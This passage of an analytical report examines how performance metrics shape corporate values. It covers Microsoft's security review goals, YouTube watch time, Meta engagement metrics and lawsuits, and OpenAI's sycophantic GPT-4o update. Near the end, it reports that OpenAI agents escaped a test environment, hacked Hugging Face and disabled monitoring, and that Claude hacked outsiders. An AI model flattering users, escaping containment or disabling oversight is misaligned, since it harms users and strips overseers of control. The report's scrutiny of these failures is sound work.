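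| Part of Nadella's target pay | Amount at target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $2.5 million | Fixed |
| Bonus: revenue and operating income | $5.25 million | 117% |
| Bonus: security | $0.75 million | 140% |
| Bonus: products, customers and stakeholders | $0.75 million | 160% |
| Bonus: culture | $0.75 million | 155% |
| Shares, based on growth in four kinds of revenue | $50 million | 104%, before an adjustment for shareholder returns |

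Security made up 10% of Nadella's bonus but only 1.25% of his total target pay. Xbox revenue counted for 15% of his share awards, or about $7.5 million, so roughly ten times as much of his pay depended on video games as on security. The following year his pay fell to $90.6 million on weaker Xbox revenue, according to *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026). If the board had scored security at zero in 2025, he would have lost $1.05 million.

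The board justified its score of 140% mainly by what Microsoft had done. It cited the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security, "quantifiable progress" in every part of the initiative, a new programme with European governments, and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. It didn't cite the number of breaches or their effects on customers. The hospitals presumably benefited, but helping them is weak evidence of whether Microsoft's own products had become safer.

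The pay link may still have had some effect. Executives may focus on a small goal because the board will ask about it, as Flammer and colleagues suggested for social goals. These executives also had to discuss security every week, which may have mattered more than the money.

### What the progress reports measure

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024) summarises the company's first progress report on the initiative, from September 2024. Posts with the same title followed in April 2025, November 2025 and July 2026. Many of their figures count safeguards that Microsoft has installed, so they measure neither activity nor outcomes.

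| Published figure | Date of report | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 employees took part in the security academy | April 2025 | Activity |
| 99% of employees completed two courses | April 2025 | Activity |
| 95% completed a course on AI-powered attacks | November 2025 | Activity |
| Sign-in tokens checked by standard software: 73%, then 90% | September 2024, April 2025 | Safeguard |
| Logins that resist phishing: 92%, 99.6%, then 99.97% | April and November 2025, July 2026 | Safeguard |
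| Engineers' sentiment about security up nine points | November 2025 | Attitude |
| 73% success in fixing cloud vulnerabilities within a shortened time | April 2025 | Close to an outcome |
| $4 billion of attempted fraud stopped | April 2025 | Outcome, as estimated by Microsoft |

The safeguard figures are better evidence than the training figures. A login method that resists phishing protects an account even if its owner falls for a fake website, while someone who has finished a course can still be fooled by one. However, some of the improvement could come from Microsoft changing what it counted. The 92% refers to employees' "productivity accounts", the 99.6% to employees and devices, and the 99.97% to pairs of users and devices.

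Some of the reported progress also came before the new reviews. In September 2024, Microsoft listed the removal of 730,000 unused applications among its achievements, but it had already reported the same number in May, three months before Hogan's memo. By July 2026 the total had reached 1.4 million, so the new reviews could have contributed to only about half of the removals.

The 73% figure is the most informative about whether Microsoft protects its customers. The company missed its shortened deadline for more than a quarter of the vulnerabilities. It had just extended the scheme to more products and less serious flaws, which may have lowered the success rate. Microsoft's summaries from November 2025 and July 2026 don't update the figure, so they don't show a trend.

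Progress on the initiative's 28 objectives looks slower than the individual percentages suggest. In April 2025, five were nearing completion and 11 had made "significant progress". Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) put the number making significant progress at 12. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that had reached their target, three that were nearly there and 12 that had made significant progress. If there were still 28, the other ten had not made significant progress more than two years after the initiative expanded. Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus* reports that, in April 2025, 93% of Microsoft's own services had plans to move to labelled network addresses, which help confine an intruder to one part of the network, but Microsoft had labelled only 20% of the addresses.

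Microsoft treats the sentiment score as an early sign of whether engineers will keep using a safeguard or work around it. Its *Operationalizing security* distinguishes "getting green" on a measure from "staying green", because old accounts and settings return after a clean-up. That is a sensible reason to survey engineers, but employees who know that security affects their reviews have a reason to sound enthusiastic about it. The nine-point rise is also measured from February 2024, before the pay link or the review question existed.

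### Later attacks and outside opinion

Serious attacks continued after the review change. In July 2025, almost a year later, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, and broke into hundreds of organisations that ran it on their own servers. Microsoft had released an incomplete fix earlier that month, and attackers got around it. This was a bad result for a company that had promised to put security above everything else. But it is weak evidence about the effect of the reviews, because SharePoint contains a lot of old code and a single attack depends heavily on what the attackers happen to find.

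Independent assessments are scarce. The Cyber Safety Review Board could have reviewed Microsoft again to see whether its culture had improved, but the US government dismissed the board's members in January 2025. Practical 365, a website for people who manage Microsoft software, says it is difficult to tell from the outside whether the initiative is working. It qualifies its statement that Microsoft has tied pay to security with the words "supposed to be". Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* says the company seems sincere but rejects its claim to be running the largest security engineering effort in history. Microsoft had to stop developing its main software during a security campaign in 2002, but it did not do so for this initiative.

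Stopping development removes the conflict between shipping and security for a while, whereas a review question leaves each team to settle it. Digitpatrox describes a 2025 case that suggests how a team might settle it under pressure. Microsoft quickly added a coding model from Elon Musk's company xAI to GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers, and an anonymous employee complained of "a rushed security review" and a "coerced and unwilling engineering team". Everyone involved should have had a security priority in their review at the time, and that priority was supposed to change this sort of decision. This is only one person's account, and Microsoft was more cautious with another xAI model, Grok 4, which it first tested privately with potential customers.

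### Why nobody can isolate the effect of the reviews

If Microsoft's products became more secure after August 2024, the change to performance reviews is only one possible cause. Within about a year, the company also reassigned thousands of engineers, appointed deputy security chiefs, set OKRs and changed executives' pay. An engineer who deleted unused accounts that autumn may have done so because of the review, or because a vice president asked about it every week.

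Microsoft also acted after two unusually bad breaches, so the next two years would probably have looked better even if the company had done nothing. Attackers changed too, and by 2026 they could use AI to find flaws much faster. A rise in discovered vulnerabilities could mean that the code got worse or that people searched it harder.

Microsoft could have run a better test by introducing the question in some divisions six months before others and comparing how quickly each fixed its vulnerabilities. Hogan's memo did describe a staggered start, in which most employees got access at once and those in some other countries got it later. But teams in several countries often work on the same product, so comparing countries would be a poor way to measure how secure the products were.

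### Is the security goal still in force?

Microsoft dropped the "core priority" in November 2025, about 15 months after introducing it. Employees no longer had to answer the separate question about security. A simpler form asked about their results, how they achieved them, recent setbacks and future goals. But Microsoft told staff that "at least one goal" still had to focus on security. Business Chief's *Why is Microsoft Rolling Back its DEI Commitments?* describes security as the only subject that everyone must address.

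So employees still had to plan something about security, but they no longer had to explain on the form what they had achieved. Microsoft's progress report that month quoted a vice president calling security "a core priority for every single employee", though this was becoming less true of the reviews.

Microsoft's later statements are vaguer. In February, Nadella (2026), in *Updates in two of our core priorities*, still called security and quality "core priorities", but meant priorities of the whole company. The message was mostly about personnel changes, including a new head of security, and didn't mention employees' reviews. In July 2026, Microsoft called security "a core responsibility for every employee" and mentioned strengthening its performance expectations. This is consistent with the security goal still being compulsory, but doesn't confirm it.

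The same revision, in 2025, dropped a requirement that all Microsoft employees set a goal about diversity and inclusion, months after President Trump ordered action against diversity programmes. Such goals included taking a course or leading a difficult conversation (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft's chief diversity officer had argued that the work couldn't be left to a specialist department, much as Hogan later argued about security. The requirement had lasted for years, but its removal evidently met little resistance. One employee who supported diversity programmes told Warren that the requirement had seemed "completely insincere and performative" from the start.

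### How closely security resembles fairness

Security is easier to put into a performance review than fairness, because people largely agree on what counts as an improvement. Hardly anyone objects to deleting an unused account or fixing a known flaw. The hiring tool, by contrast, passed one fairness test and would have failed another. An engineer told to "do security" when priorities conflict knows roughly what to do, but the same instruction about fairness would start an argument about which kind was meant.

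Security teams also get more help from outsiders. Public catalogues list known vulnerabilities, and Microsoft had awarded $17 million to encourage researchers to report flaws responsibly. But a woman whom the hiring tool wrongly rejects usually doesn't know it happened, so she can't report it, and no catalogue lists her case.

Companies also have a stronger commercial interest in security than in responsible AI. Microsoft sells security products to nearly 1.5 million customers, who may leave if it can't protect itself. An applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software isn't the software company's customer, and the employer who bought the software may never notice the mistake.

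But security and responsible AI work are both hard to reward, because they can delay a launch and they succeed when something doesn't happen. Some AI safety work is also security work, such as stopping hidden instructions on a web page from hijacking an agent, and Microsoft's approach should transfer to it fairly well. The approach is less promising for fairness work. Microsoft had security incidents it could count, a strong commercial motive and a direct order from its chief executive, and it is still unclear whether the review question changed anything.

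### Facebook's bonus for progress on social issues

In February 2019, while Facebook was still dealing with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told employees that their bonuses would depend partly on the company's progress on major social issues facing the internet. The other criteria included building new products, supporting businesses and being more open about the company's work.

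This goal entered the formula through a company-wide score. An engineer who held back a feature because it might spread false stories would lower their own rating but hardly affect a score shared with tens of thousands of colleagues. An individual goal like Microsoft's doesn't have this weakness. A shared score could still influence the few executives whose decisions affect the whole company, and it doesn't require employees whose work is unrelated to misinformation, such as payroll clerks, to show personal progress against it.

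The effect of the change is hard to judge because Facebook combined social issues with its other priorities in a single company score. A high score might reflect better moderation or a good year for advertising. Progress on social issues also had no natural unit of measurement, so Facebook's leaders had to decide how much the company had made.

### Documentation as a KPI

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reports that some AI practitioners now have a KPI for documenting how they evaluate models. In interviews Rakova and colleagues held in 2019, people working on responsible AI mostly wished for such a KPI. Now, at least at a few companies, an engineer can get credit for a day spent recording a model's weaknesses.

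The review relies on two of its 161 studies for this, so it shows that such KPIs exist, not that they are common. Documentation KPIs also measure activity rather than outcomes. Documentation can help a later team avoid repeating a mistake or help a reviewer ask a better question, but an engineer can meet the target with a long, accurate description of a fault that nobody fixes. The review recommends that researchers evaluate such measures as part of a company's whole way of working and follow them over time. For this KPI, they would check whether teams that wrote better documentation went on to release different models.

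### Reviews that grade employees on using AI

Targets for using AI spread much faster. In April 2025, the chief executive of Shopify, an online shopping company, announced that it would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews. That summer, a senior Microsoft executive told managers to consider AI use when assessing employees. Some Microsoft engineers therefore had a security priority and were also expected to use AI in the same review period.

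These goals can conflict. AI can write code faster than people can check it, and an engineer under pressure to use AI may spend less time looking for flaws. The goals can also support each other. By July 2026, Microsoft had an AI system that searched its cloud services for weaknesses, and its engineers confirmed more than 90% of what the system found. Which effect is larger depends on whether managers reward finding flaws or just using the tool.

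AI usage is very easy to measure because suppliers bill by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. It is also very easy to inflate, since an employee who needs a higher number can ask an agent to summarise documents that nobody will read, or let it run all night on a task that doesn't matter. This is an unusually clear example of Goodhart's law because generating the wasted work takes the employee almost no effort.

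Stoller (2026) interviewed Tim Seamans, who leads AI adoption at the cybersecurity company Mimecast, for *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*. Managers there take AI into account in reviews, and about half of employees have set goals such as earning a certificate or learning to build a team of agents. But Seamans says the company doesn't reward people for how much they use AI or how much time they save. It bases bonuses partly on company-wide results, which staff could in theory achieve without AI.

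In practice, usage still matters. Mimecast's managers get regular reports, written by AI agents, on each employee's AI use and token efficiency. The agents also pick out "champions" for managers to praise on team calls. Seamans says that employees who don't adopt an "AI-native mindset" would tend to get a rating below expectations. Employees who know about these reports have a good reason to keep their AI use up, whatever the official policy. The efficiency figure should at least discourage them from leaving agents running for no purpose.

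Stoller's account comes from the person who runs the scheme, and includes no employees' views or evidence that the reviews improved anyone's work. None of the goals Seamans describes rewards checking an AI's output or deciding not to use AI for an unsuitable task. He advises other companies not to prescribe how employees apply AI. That leaves room for good judgement, but when a careful employee decides not to use AI, the manager's report will mainly show lower use.

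## Case histories of products steered by usage metrics

Product teams have usage targets too, and their choices affect everyone who uses the product. OpenAI, YouTube and Facebook each professed a value that conflicted with a measure of use. Leaks, lawsuits and the companies' own accounts have revealed much about how they handled the conflict. These cases aren't typical. Outsiders know about them because something went wrong, and a team that quietly gave up some growth to avoid a harm would have had little reason to say so publicly.

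### OpenAI's sycophantic update

A sycophantic chatbot flatters its users and agrees with them whether or not they are right. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025).

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told them that the company began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023. This was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure.

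That month OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's own account of what followed. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

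The company then ran an A/B test of the update with a small number of users, looking again at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Users' approval therefore helped both to train the model and to decide whether to release it. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well in a test of whether it pleases them, so the A/B test was a poor way to discover that the training signal had become a bad measure of quality, as described by Goodhart's law.

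The other checks had gaps. Offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of questions to the model, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. One was feasible, since Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

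Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users were more likely to return daily to the favoured version, known internally as HH. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to HH and thought it felt off. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI says some expert testers found the behaviour slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem in chat without recording it as a test result. OpenAI's decision to overrule the objection is easier to excuse if staff expressed only vague unease than if they specifically warned about sycophancy.

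OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April because the users in the test had liked the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Complaints started at once. ChatGPT reportedly told a user it was proud of them when they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

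OpenAI withdrew the April update but only went back as far as a version from March, even though Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained publicly that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The April update lasted only a few days, so it can't have caused all of these cases, and some of the people might have become ill anyway.

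OpenAI also changed its launch rules. It promised to treat behaviour such as deception, or an unsuitable personality, as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement and the A/B test looks good. It said it would add sycophancy tests and let volunteers try some models early. In the two-task model's terms, OpenAI made avoiding this kind of harm a condition of launching instead of weighing the harm against usage. The Model Behavior team's doubts should now count for much more, at least on paper. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for outsiders to verify them.

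OpenAI defends its metrics in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), saying it cares more about whether people finish what they came to do than about clicks or time spent. It also watches whether they return, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

How often people return to a tool meant to save time is a fairer measure of it than how long they spend using it. But someone who has become emotionally dependent on a chatbot also returns every day. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may use it more, but it does suggest that a team can't assume frequent users are satisfied.

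Usage goals weren't the only cause of the failure. OpenAI had tested several changes separately and each had looked beneficial, but together they may have made the model flattering. A company without growth targets could have made the same mistake. Georgetown Law also points to earlier departures of safety staff and a reported cut in the time for safety testing. Willison (2025), in a post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, puts most weight on OpenAI's final decision to trust its test results over its testers' doubts. That reading fits the company's own account best. OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy because it hadn't built a test for it, but testers had still voiced doubts, and OpenAI released the model because users liked it.

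### YouTube's billion hours

YouTube adopted watch time as a target to replace view counts, which reward a misleading title as much as a good video. In *You know what's cool?* (2017), YouTube explained that watch time had seemed a better guide to whether a viewer enjoyed a video. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the change was meant to reduce deceptive "clickbait".

Cristos Goodrow, who was responsible for search and discovery, emailed YouTube's leaders in September 2011 to argue for pursuing watch time. The email began "All other things being equal, our goal is to increase [video] watch time", according to Corby-Tuech's *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*. A year later the leaders set a target of a billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016, ten times the level at the time. Efrati's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts* reports that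 the target was to matter more than any other metric, including revenue, and to guide every major decision. That priority left far less room for other aims than Goodrow's "all other things being equal" had.

The target seems to have motivated people, as psychologists who study goals would expect. MediaPost quotes Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, as later recalling her thought that "such a clear and measurable objective would energize people". YouTube reached a billion hours in October 2016, two months early. Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples* attributes this partly to many small changes that each raised watch time by about 0.2%. A hundred such changes would raise it by about 22%. An engineer working on one of them would hardly notice a choice between growth and some other value, and so would have little occasion to object.

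Critics inside and outside YouTube said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. By 2019 the company was working on new metrics for quality and responsibility, and executives talked about rewarding videos according to a "rubric for responsibility". But YouTube declined to discuss the new metrics with Fortune and wouldn't say whether it had abandoned watch time. Shortform describes the later measure as user satisfaction, based partly on likes and dislikes.

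Likes have the same weakness as ChatGPT's thumbs-up, since people often like to hear that they are right. They also don't measure how a video affects people who don't watch it, such as a neighbour it lies about. A measure of responsibility would have to include such effects, and in 2019 YouTube didn't explain how it would do that.

Goodrow defended the target under oath in February 2026, at a Los Angeles trial over harm to a young user of Instagram and YouTube. The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) reports that he said YouTube was designed to give people the most value, not to maximise time. He argued that viewers who scroll a lot get frustrated, so YouTube would see endless scrolling as a failure of its recommendations. The plaintiff's lawyer replied that Goodrow's pay had risen with the company's share price, but that is true of most executives who own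 shares and is weak evidence about this goal.

Goodrow's point about scrolling is reasonable, but it doesn't cover autoplay, which the lawyer also raised. Autoplay can add hours of watch time without the viewer choosing anything. Whatever YouTube was designed for, its leaders had set a numerical target for watch time and no target of similar importance for value.

The target's effect on the videos people saw is harder to establish. Watch time would probably have grown a lot anyway as more people bought smartphones, and a larger YouTube would have contained more offensive videos under any metric. Independent auditors can create test accounts and record what YouTube recommends to those accounts, but they can't observe what it would have recommended if engineers had pursued a different goal. YouTube could find out by using watch time to rank videos for some users and satisfaction for others,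 then comparing what each group saw.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook also adopted a usage metric that sounded better than time spent, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), according to Gizmodo Australia, which published internal documents about how the company ranks posts. Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked thousands of pages in 2021. In *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users*, Ortutay (2021) found that those pages contained abundant data on harm and hesitant attempts at solutions.

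Lawyers for six school districts describe the ranking system in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief in their lawsuit against Facebook's parent company, Meta, and other firms. For each post, the system predicts how likely a user is to react in ways such as liking or resharing it. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and shows the post with the highest total first. The lawyers chose their quotations to support their case, but most of those about Meta come from its own documents or from sworn testimony.

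The weights therefore determine what counts as "meaningful" in practice. One employee noted that the system gave an angry reaction four times the weight of a like, even though Zuckerberg had suggested anger as a way to show dislike of a post. In a simplified system that counts only those two reactions, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of an angry reaction would score 0.14. A post with a 3% chance of a like and a 4% chance of an angry reaction would score higher, at 0.19.

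First post: 0.10 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.14

Second post: 0.03 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.19

The second post wins, although it's more likely to anger the user than please them. Meta's staff saw a similar problem on Instagram. An internal slide described meaningful interactions there as "highly related to harmful content", including hate speech.

In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, took several proposals to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. One would have removed the boost the system gave to posts likely to be reshared in long chains. Stepanov reported in an internal memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but didn't think the company could "go broad" with it. She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

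A proposal to reduce harm thus had to pass a test on the metric that may have contributed to the harm. Launches that increased usage don't seem to have faced an equally strict test for harm. According to another slide quoted in the school districts' brief, Meta made more than 100 product launches in the first half of 2021, and 17 of them led to "integrity regressions", its term for setbacks in controlling harmful content. The districts' lawyers allege that Meta knowingly made its short-video feature, Reels, less safe. The slide alone shows only that staff had counted the regressions, which they may have discovered after the launches.

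The slide also includes a count of the launches that caused no recorded trouble, which these case histories usually lack. At most 17% of launches led to a regression, so anyone who knew only about the failures would badly overestimate how common they were. However, a witness testified that Meta hadn't tested how the launches affected one another, and that they did later cause regressions as they accumulated. OpenAI had the same problem with changes that looked harmless individually.

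Facebook's leaders had a legitimate reason to ask what would be lost in a safety change. People reshare lies, but they also reshare appeals for help after a flood, so a change that suppresses both isn't obviously an improvement. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, later testified that there is always a trade-off between safety and speech and that users dislike losing options, Good Morning America reported. But the meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric was a poor way to judge that trade-off, because a drop after a change couldn't by itself show whether Facebook had lost friendly conversations or angry ones.

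The slide about harmful content doesn't prove that the metric caused the harm either. Provocative posts attract comments on any social network, and Americans had many reasons to argue between 2018 and 2020. To isolate the metric's effect, Facebook would have had to compare users whose posts it ranked by MSI with users whose posts it ranked another way.

### What the lawsuits revealed about Meta's goals

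In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a 20-year-old plaintiff known as Kaley, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). In August several states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California. Both trials brought out documents about the time users spend on the companies' products. Meta's leaders had repeatedly played down time spent as a goal, and Zuckerberg told Congress in 2024 that the company didn't set its teams the goal of maximising it.

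Court reports in Aletihad (2026), The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’*, California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* and Daily Journal describe the main exhibits.

| Period | Document | Goal or projection | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015 | Zuckerberg's emails | Raise time spent by double-digit percentages | Aletihad |
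| 2016 | Internal email | "Teen time spent" as Instagram's overall goal | The Next Web |
| 2022 | Mosseri's performance review | Cultural relevance, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens" | California Insider |
| 2023–2026 | Internal "milestones" | Daily use per person up from 40 to 46 minutes | Daily Journal |

In a deposition for a New Mexico case, reported by Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg accepted that time spent had been a major engagement goal at Meta but said the company had focused on other metrics since about 2017. In Los Angeles he called time a "proxy" for whether people found Instagram valuable.

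The milestones are compatible with this defence, because a company can forecast growth without rewarding anyone for it. The rise from 40 to 46 minutes is 15% over three years, or just under 5% a year. Mosseri's performance review is harder to reconcile with the defence, because five years after the supposed change, the head of Instagram described his primary goal as something the company measured partly by time.

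Joshua Simons, a former Facebook research scientist who is now a British member of parliament, testified that bonuses went to teams that significantly boosted engagement, including time spent and frequency of visits. One former employee's account can't show how large these bonuses were or how long the practice lasted. But a bonus for a team's own results would have been a much stronger incentive than Facebook's company-wide score for progress on social issues.

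Zuckerberg also argued more generally from a "basic assumption", quoted in another Fortune report (2026), that people use something more if it's valuable to them. This may often be true, but people can also use something more without valuing it more. In 2020 Instagram staff wrote that teenagers complained bitterly that posts didn't appear in chronological order, and that many said this was the one thing they would change. The staff also noted that the existing order increased time spent. People can be wrong about what they would enjoy, so the complaints aren't decisive, but here usage clearly conflicted with what users said they wanted. Another employee complained that "survey based metrics don't have a level playing ground with behavioral metrics".

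In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to throw out the states' claims before trial. Her ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), quotes an employee's worry that pursuing more sessions "incentivizes us to make our product more addictive" and an internal comment that tools such as Take a Break "served as proof points but weren't effective at reducing behaviors". At that stage a judge has to read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the motion, here the states, so the ruling established that these matters deserved a trial but did not decide whether the states were right.

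One exhibit suggests that overuse could also hurt Meta's business. In a 2023 presentation, staff reported that 56% of the teenage Instagram users they surveyed found it hard to manage their time on social media. Those who said social media interfered with their lives were considerably more likely to delete the app. A company that judged its product over several years would therefore have a business reason to prevent overuse, but a team with a target for the current quarter would have little reason to do so.

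At the trial, Meta's lawyer conceded that some users struggle but argued that research shows no clear link between teenagers' social media use and lower wellbeing. In one internal survey, a fifth of teenagers said they felt worse after using Meta's apps, while 41% responded positively. This dispute mattered a great deal for Meta's liability but matters less for judging how usage goals affected decisions, because a company can give too little weight to a suspected harm even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

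Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who later advised Instagram on wellbeing, suggested in his testimony that better measures could have helped. He described Meta as "incredible at taking a metric and reducing it". Meta already had a measure of harm called prevalence, but Béjar had warned a senior executive that it differed widely from what users reported. In a 2021 survey of 13- to 15-year-olds, 27% had witnessed bullying within a single week and 13% had received unwanted sexual advances. Users may report experiences that break none of Meta's rules, so the two figures needn't match. But a team could meet a target for prevalence while many teenagers continued to have bad experiences.

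Meta settled on 26 August, eight days after the trial began, without admitting wrongdoing. Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that it will pay about $17 billion over ten years, which works out at less than 1% of its 2025 revenue each year. It also agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, no push notifications during school hours and limits on features such as "like" counts. In 2021 the technology blogger Tsai quoted a report that Instagram had dropped a plan to hide those counts because tests showed it would hurt advertising. If that report was right, the states obtained a change that Instagram had rejected because of its effect on a business metric.

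The settlement relies on rules instead of rewards, and the reported terms don't mention employees' reviews or bonuses. An independent auditor will assess whether the safety features work, which should produce better evidence than any of the internal documents. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and making their own payments, which shows that Meta is worried about competitors. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, describes a different objection, that some of these concessions would have been unconstitutional if a law or court had imposed them.

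### Cases where protection won, at least for a time

Facebook appears to have adopted a narrow version of the change Stepanov proposed. Gizmodo's list of leaked documents includes a launch announcement titled "Replacing Downstream Impact for Civic and Health". Together with Zuckerberg's reluctance to "go broad", this suggests that the company removed the resharing boost for political and health posts and kept it elsewhere. The title doesn't show how much usage Facebook gave up, so the company may have accepted the change only because the loss was small. Almost a year and a half after the memo, Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding a similar approach.

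OpenAI is a clearer example. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less likely to validate whatever users said and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had accepted some loss of appeal in exchange for safety, which it had failed to do in April.

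In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, saying the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever. According to four employees, he wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could make ChatGPT friendlier again.

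This wasn't necessarily a retreat, because letting adults choose a warmer tone is different from making the model flatter everyone, and an update that October was meant to make the model better at recognising people in distress. But Turley's message had described the safer model as a commercial problem and set a numerical target for solving it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report no equally prominent target for users' wellbeing.

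It's unclear whether OpenAI kept to its new launch rules in 2026. The failures of its AI agents that year involved different risks, so they are a poor test of rules about a chatbot's personality. Better evidence would be a model that OpenAI held back because its testers disliked it, despite good A/B test results. Outsiders would be unlikely to hear about such a decision unless the company publicised it.

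## Lawsuits, investigations and staff accounts from AI laboratories

Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic, including a state attorney general, dismissed employees and campaigners, say the gap between principles and practice is no narrower there than at a social network, even though both companies describe the safe development of AI as part of their purpose. These critics all have reasons to make the companies look bad, and the companies have equally strong reasons to make themselves look good. It therefore matters whether a claim is an unproven allegation, an admission by the company, an independent finding or an opinion.

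### California's complaint against OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", and that the Hugging Face hack was a predictable result.

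| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's culture led to the attack | Allegation |
| OpenAI broke its own internal policies | Allegation |
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before, that agents had escaped | Allegation |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing | Admission, according to Bonta |
| Agents working inside OpenAI were able to disable monitoring | Admission, which OpenAI made in October |

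Bonta makes the allegations on "information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they believe but don't know at first hand. This matters most for the claim about culture. Internal messages would be the best evidence for it, as they were in the cases against Meta, but Bonta complains that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Unless employees have given him documents, he is probably inferring the culture from what the company did. A company that cared a great deal about safety could have done the same things if it was overconfident about the test environment.

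The claim about internal policies would be easier to prove, because a court can compare a written rule with a record of what staff did. If OpenAI ignored its rules, the failure was decoupling. If staff followed the rules and the agents escaped anyway, the failure was a gap between means and ends, and stricter enforcement wouldn't have helped.

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret. Bonta doesn't say how many tests there were or define losing control, so a brief visit to a forbidden website might count the same as the attack on Hugging Face. A company that monitored its agents badly would also find fewer cases to admit. Most importantly, the total doesn't show how many cases OpenAI knew about before July, which would help a court decide whether the attack was foreseeable.

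OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. His first point has some support. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Anthropic later retreated from the letter. If laboratories with different cultures have similar accidents, OpenAI's culture is a less convincing explanation for the accidents at OpenAI. But a shared technical problem doesn't explain why OpenAI failed to notice an attack that lasted more than two days.

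OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incident, and METR released a detailed report in late August. METR examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, so its report is better evidence of what the agents did than of why managers let the tests go ahead.

### The 2024 open letter and California's whistleblower law

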